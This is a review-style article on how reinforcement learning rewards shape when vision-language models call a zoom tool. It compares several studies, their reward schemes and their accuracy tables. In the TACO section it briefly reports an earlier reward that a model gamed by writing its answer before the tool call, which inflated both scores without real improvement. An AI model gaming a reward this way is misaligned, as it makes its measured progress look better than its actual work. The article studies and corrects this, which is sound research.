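|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | about 2% | 59.2% |
| The same, with tools banned throughout | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for right answers that used a tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Reward for right answers, plus encouragement to vary | about 3% | 62.9% |
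| Encouragement to vary, with tools banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The model scored 0.7 points higher when it zoomed on every question instead of 2% of them, so it lost little by rarely zooming on these questions. On another benchmark of depth and distance, the bonus lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 74.5%.

Kim and colleagues found that the bonus produced about three times as many crops per question as the plain reward, but the crops overlapped just as much. On the question about the man, the model trained with the plain reward kept returning to his upper body. The "encouragement to vary" is an extra term that takes effect when the model's wording becomes too predictable. With this term, the model also looked at other relevant places, such as a stroller, and became more accurate even though it had almost stopped zooming by the end.

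*Diversity Over Frequency* concludes that tools act as scaffolding during training, and its conference summary compares them to training wheels. The best evidence for this is the 5.1-point gap between the two runs that encouraged variety, which differed only in whether the model could zoom. The 1.1-point loss from banning tools under the plain reward is much weaker evidence, because two runs of the same training could differ by that much.

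The cause of the decline in zooming is less clear. Attempts with a zoom are longer, and Kim and colleagues suspect that training favors shorter ones. But the decline occurred even though they had taken two steps to remove this preference, including not counting attempts that ran out of turns as failures. It also occurred with a larger training set and with a different model that used several kinds of tool to answer questions about medical images. On the medical images, the three kinds of reward ranked in the same order, with accuracies of 46.3%, 47.2% and 48.8%.

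### Separating the model's gains from the tool's

Ma and colleagues wanted to separate what a model learns about using a tool from what it learns about reading images without one. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with a zoom tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They used about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only right answers. They tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks at 21 points during training.

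At each point in training, the change in accuracy with the tool available equals the change in accuracy without it plus the change in the gap between the two. Ma and colleagues summed the absolute values of both parts over all of training. The change in the gap made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, the change in the gap was negative because accuracy without the tool rose faster than accuracy with it, so the 22% is not a share of its improvement.

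They then split the gap itself, G, into four parts:

G = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm.

Call gain comes from questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it. No-call gain comes from questions whose answers change from wrong to right when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it. The two kinds of harm come from answers that change from right to wrong in the same two cases.

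Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without the tool. When the tool is available, it calls it on 20 of the 40 questions it had failed and corrects 8 of them, and 2 of the other 20 become right without a call. Among the 60 it had answered correctly, 3 become wrong after a call and 1 without a call. The gap is

8 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 6 points.

Each part is also a product of three factors. In this example, the call gain of 8 points is the share of questions the model gets wrong without the tool (40%), times the share of those on which it calls the tool (50%), times the share of those calls that correct the answer (40%). A low call gain can therefore mean that the model has few errors to correct, that it seldom calls the tool on them, or that its calls rarely correct the answer.

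In both models, the harm from tools fell during training. Call gain rose early then leveled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and it declined in Qwen3-VL as the model made fewer errors without the tool. Tool calls did not get better at correcting the remaining errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool more than to master it.

They also repeated the training without the tool. When tested without it, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%. So having the tool during training did little to help the models answer without it. The difference from Kim and colleagues' result may be due to the questions, since finding a small detail needs less exploration than working out how objects relate in space.

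Unlike the spatial questions, these benchmarks also provide evidence of under-use. On three of them, the trained Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions both with and without the tool, and it had failed the same questions before training. It did not call the tool on 271 of them. Two of the researchers checked a random 100 of these 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool on 82. If the sample is typical, about 220 of the 370 failures (60%) were cases where the model should have called the tool but didn't.

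Zooming would not necessarily have corrected all of them. In the 99 failures where the model did call the tool, it cropped the wrong place in 52 and misread a good crop in 37. According to Hu, Lee and colleagues' equation, when a model crops this poorly, training does little to teach it to zoom. The study did not measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether the model was sure of its answers when it didn't call the tool.

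### Zooming when there is nothing to find

Other models always zoom in. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* tests this with grids of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. The model has to tell whether a numbered cell contains a muffin or a chihuahua. The target is tiny in a grid of 256 cells, but in a grid of one cell it fills the whole image, so there is nothing to zoom in on.

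The researchers trained two models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different bonuses. The first received a bonus for a right answer if its crop was more useful than a nearby wrong crop for predicting the model's next text. The second received a bonus for zooming if it zoomed in fewer than 30% of its attempts at a question. The researchers then trained both models further, rewarding only right answers.

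On 100 single-cell images, the first model zoomed on 99% and the second on 100%. They were right on 72% and 81%. The first model made 96% of its zooms to the small cell number printed in the corner, so it often answered from a crop that showed little of the animal or muffin. Averaged over four image sizes, the same habit helped greatly on the large grids:

| | Crop-quality bonus, tool off | Crop-quality bonus, tool on | Frequency bonus, tool off | Frequency bonus, tool on |
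|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 79.0% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| 256 cells | 58.8% | 78.3% | 58.0% | 66.3% |

The first model is good at zooming but bad at deciding when to zoom. Its training gave a bonus for useful crops, and Wang and colleagues point out that such methods can improve a model's tool calls without teaching it when a call is needed. The researchers describe the model's constant zooming as a learned reflex.

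The last stage of training, which rewarded only right answers, did not remove this reflex to zoom constantly. But when the researchers gave the same training to another model, which had learned to zoom only by imitating examples, its tool use fell from 60–90% to almost zero. Hu, Lee and colleagues' equation suggests that the outcome depends on whether zooming already helps a model answer correctly when this training begins.

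A small fixed penalty on calls ended the zooming altogether, perhaps because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts at an easy question are right, and four of them zoom once for a 0.01-point penalty, the rewards are 0.99 and 1.00, with an average of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The advantages are therefore −1 and +1, as large as those for wrong and right answers in the earlier example. So even a tiny penalty strongly discourages zooming on questions that the model always gets right, and the model can then learn to zoom less on harder questions too.

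Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, describe the opposite problem. When some attempts are right and others wrong, accuracy largely determines the average and standard deviation of the rewards, so a mild penalty on tool calls has almost no effect. A heavy penalty makes the model avoid tools it needs, and it can also give right and wrong answers the same reward. With a penalty of 0.25 per call, a right answer after four calls and a wrong answer after none both earn 0 points.

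### Four attempts to teach the choice

*ToolVision* (2026) likewise links the two extremes to rewards for the answer alone and to bonuses for any tool use. To avoid both, it measures beforehand which questions need a tool. Four other projects use different methods: the work of Yan and colleagues; that of Hu, Lee and colleagues; AutoTool, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*; and *TACO* (2026), a method from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

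| Work | What it changes | Tool-use rate, or nearest measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTool | Makes the model declare "tool on" or "tool off" first, and rewards both | About 50% for most of training | 90.1% on V\* |
| *Act Wisely* | Rewards fewer calls, but only among right answers | 2%, compared with 98% under standard training | Higher than under standard training |
| *TACO* | Rewards calls that turn a wrong answer into a right one | 2.3 seconds per question on V\*, compared with 3.6 for a rival model | 89.6% on V\* |
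| *PRIOR* | Selects examples with more reasoning before each call | Lower on one benchmark, higher on two | 69.8% on five benchmarks, up from 66.2% |

AutoTool has the model declare either "tool on" or "tool off". A right answer earns 0.8 points plus a tool reward, which has a base value of 1.2 and depends on the declared mode. If the model chooses "tool on" too rarely, the reward for that mode rises. When it chooses "tool on" 20% of the time, for example, a right answer earns 2.3 points in total with a zoom and 1.7 without one. This keeps the rate near 50% for the first 60 of 80 training steps. In the last 20, the two rewards are equal, so neither mode is favored. Without the balancing, the model drifted to "tool off" and its accuracy on V\* fell to about 84%.

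A wrong answer after a zoom loses 0.6 points in the final stage, while a wrong answer without one loses nothing. Zooming therefore pays only if

p₁ − p₀ > 0.3 × (1 − p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are again the probabilities of a right answer without and with the tool. If the model is right 80% of the time without zooming, a gain of about 5 points is enough. If it is right only 20% of the time, zooming has to add more than 18 points. The penalty thus discourages zooming most on the hardest questions, where a modest gain may still be worth having.

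Ma, Zhao and colleagues are among the few who have tested a model with its tool optional, required and forbidden. They also tested it with every choice reversed:

| | V\* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses | 90.1% | 76.9% | 74.0% |
| Always "tool on" | 89.5% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Always "tool off" | 86.9% | 75.6% | 72.4% |
| Every choice reversed | 85.3% | 75.0% | 71.9% |

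Reversing the model's choices about when to zoom gave the worst result on all three benchmarks, so its decisions were better than chance. But letting the model choose got at most one or two more questions right than always zooming. The benefit was speed, as AutoTool took 25% to 45% less time than DeepEyes, which zooms nearly every time.

They also report that errors were rarer in "tool off" mode, at 1.6% compared with 8.4% on what appears to be V\*. These two figures add up to the model's overall error rate there, so they seem to be shares of all questions and don't show which mode was more accurate when the model chose it. In one failure, AutoTool was asked to count computers, judged the question easy, didn't zoom and missed the second computer. Of the cases in these studies, this one most resembles the overconfidence that Vo and colleagues suspect in o4-mini.

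*Act Wisely* rewards accuracy and limited tool use separately. One part of the reward compares all attempts at a question on whether they are right. The other compares only the right attempts and gives each 1 / (T + 1) points, where T is the number of tool calls, so an attempt with no calls gets 1 point and an attempt with one call gets half a point. This second part has no effect if fewer than two attempts are right, so on hard questions the model learns to answer correctly before it learns to make fewer calls. Yan and colleagues report that the resulting model, Metis, was more accurate than a model trained in the standard way and used tools far less.

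The method can still discourage a useful call. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with a zoom and 40% without one. Its correct answers without a zoom get a higher reward for using fewer calls, while only the accuracy reward favours zooming, so the balance depends on how the two rewards are weighted. A tool-use rate of 2% doesn't prove good judgement either, since Kim and colleagues' model reached the same rate with no reward for using fewer calls. Yan and colleagues describe the goal as a model that can gauge its own uncertainty, but the reward includes no measure of confidence.

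*TACO* measures the effect of each tool call directly. It has the model answer once before its code runs and again after it sees the result. The difference in score is +1 if the answer went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. In training, this difference has a weight of 0.15 and the final answer has a weight of 1, according to Sina's *清华大学研究团队让AI学会"该出手时才出手"* (2026), a Chinese news report. In one example, a model correctly saw that a train was white and red, cropped the picture to check, and changed its answer to white.

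An earlier approach added the two scores, but the model learned to write its answer before the call, which raised both scores without improving anything. Subtracting one from the other removes this incentive. But the difference still includes any benefit from the extra reasoning after the call, which may be large, as DeepEyes's results with random crops suggest. The measure also can't identify calls that the model should have made, because an attempt without a call has no "after" score to compare. Sina reports an average accuracy of 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, 4.4 points above the next-best model of this type. The faster answers suggest fewer calls, though shorter reasoning would also speed them up.

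*PRIOR* keeps the reward the same and changes the examples the model trains on before reinforcement learning. Examples with many tool calls averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in those with a single call. Hu, Lee and colleagues kept the 320 of 2,000 examples with the most reasoning per call. After the same reinforcement learning, having tools raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. A random selection with a similar mix of examples reached 68.4%, so the length of the reasoning accounts for at most 1.4 of the 3.5 points gained. In a larger selection, removing the middle of this reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

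The improvement was mostly in how the model used its tools. GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as a judge, rated the model's use of its code output as correct 71% of the time on one benchmark, up from 42%, and 84% on another, up from 59%. The decision to make a first call was justified more often on one benchmark (44%, up from 18%) and less often on the other (47%, down from 63%). Hu, Lee and colleagues use "tool-use calibration" to mean whether a model calls tools when they are useful, and by that standard their results are mixed.

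### From small open models to commercial ones

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, many of them versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The rewards used to train o4-mini, Gemini and Claude are not public, so we can only infer that the results apply to those models. The general mechanism is the most likely to apply, because any training that rewards right answers will favor tool calls where they help and discourage them where they don't.

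Training may well move the rate of tool use in a different direction in larger models. Claude Fable 5 gained 44 points from a zoom tool on difficult charts, and with gains that large, the same reward should make zooming more common on such questions. If a company also penalizes time or tokens during training, that would push the rate back down. The same reward could also favor one operation over another, which might be why Gemini 3 Flash zooms without being asked but rotates images only on request.

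o4-mini got the altered-animal questions right 8% of the time with a tool call and never without one. If its training included questions like these, C − D would have been only about 0.08, a weak incentive to zoom. If it didn't, the model's behavior on them came from habits it had formed on other pictures. In either case, o4-mini could have learned to skip its tools even when it wasn't confident in its answers.
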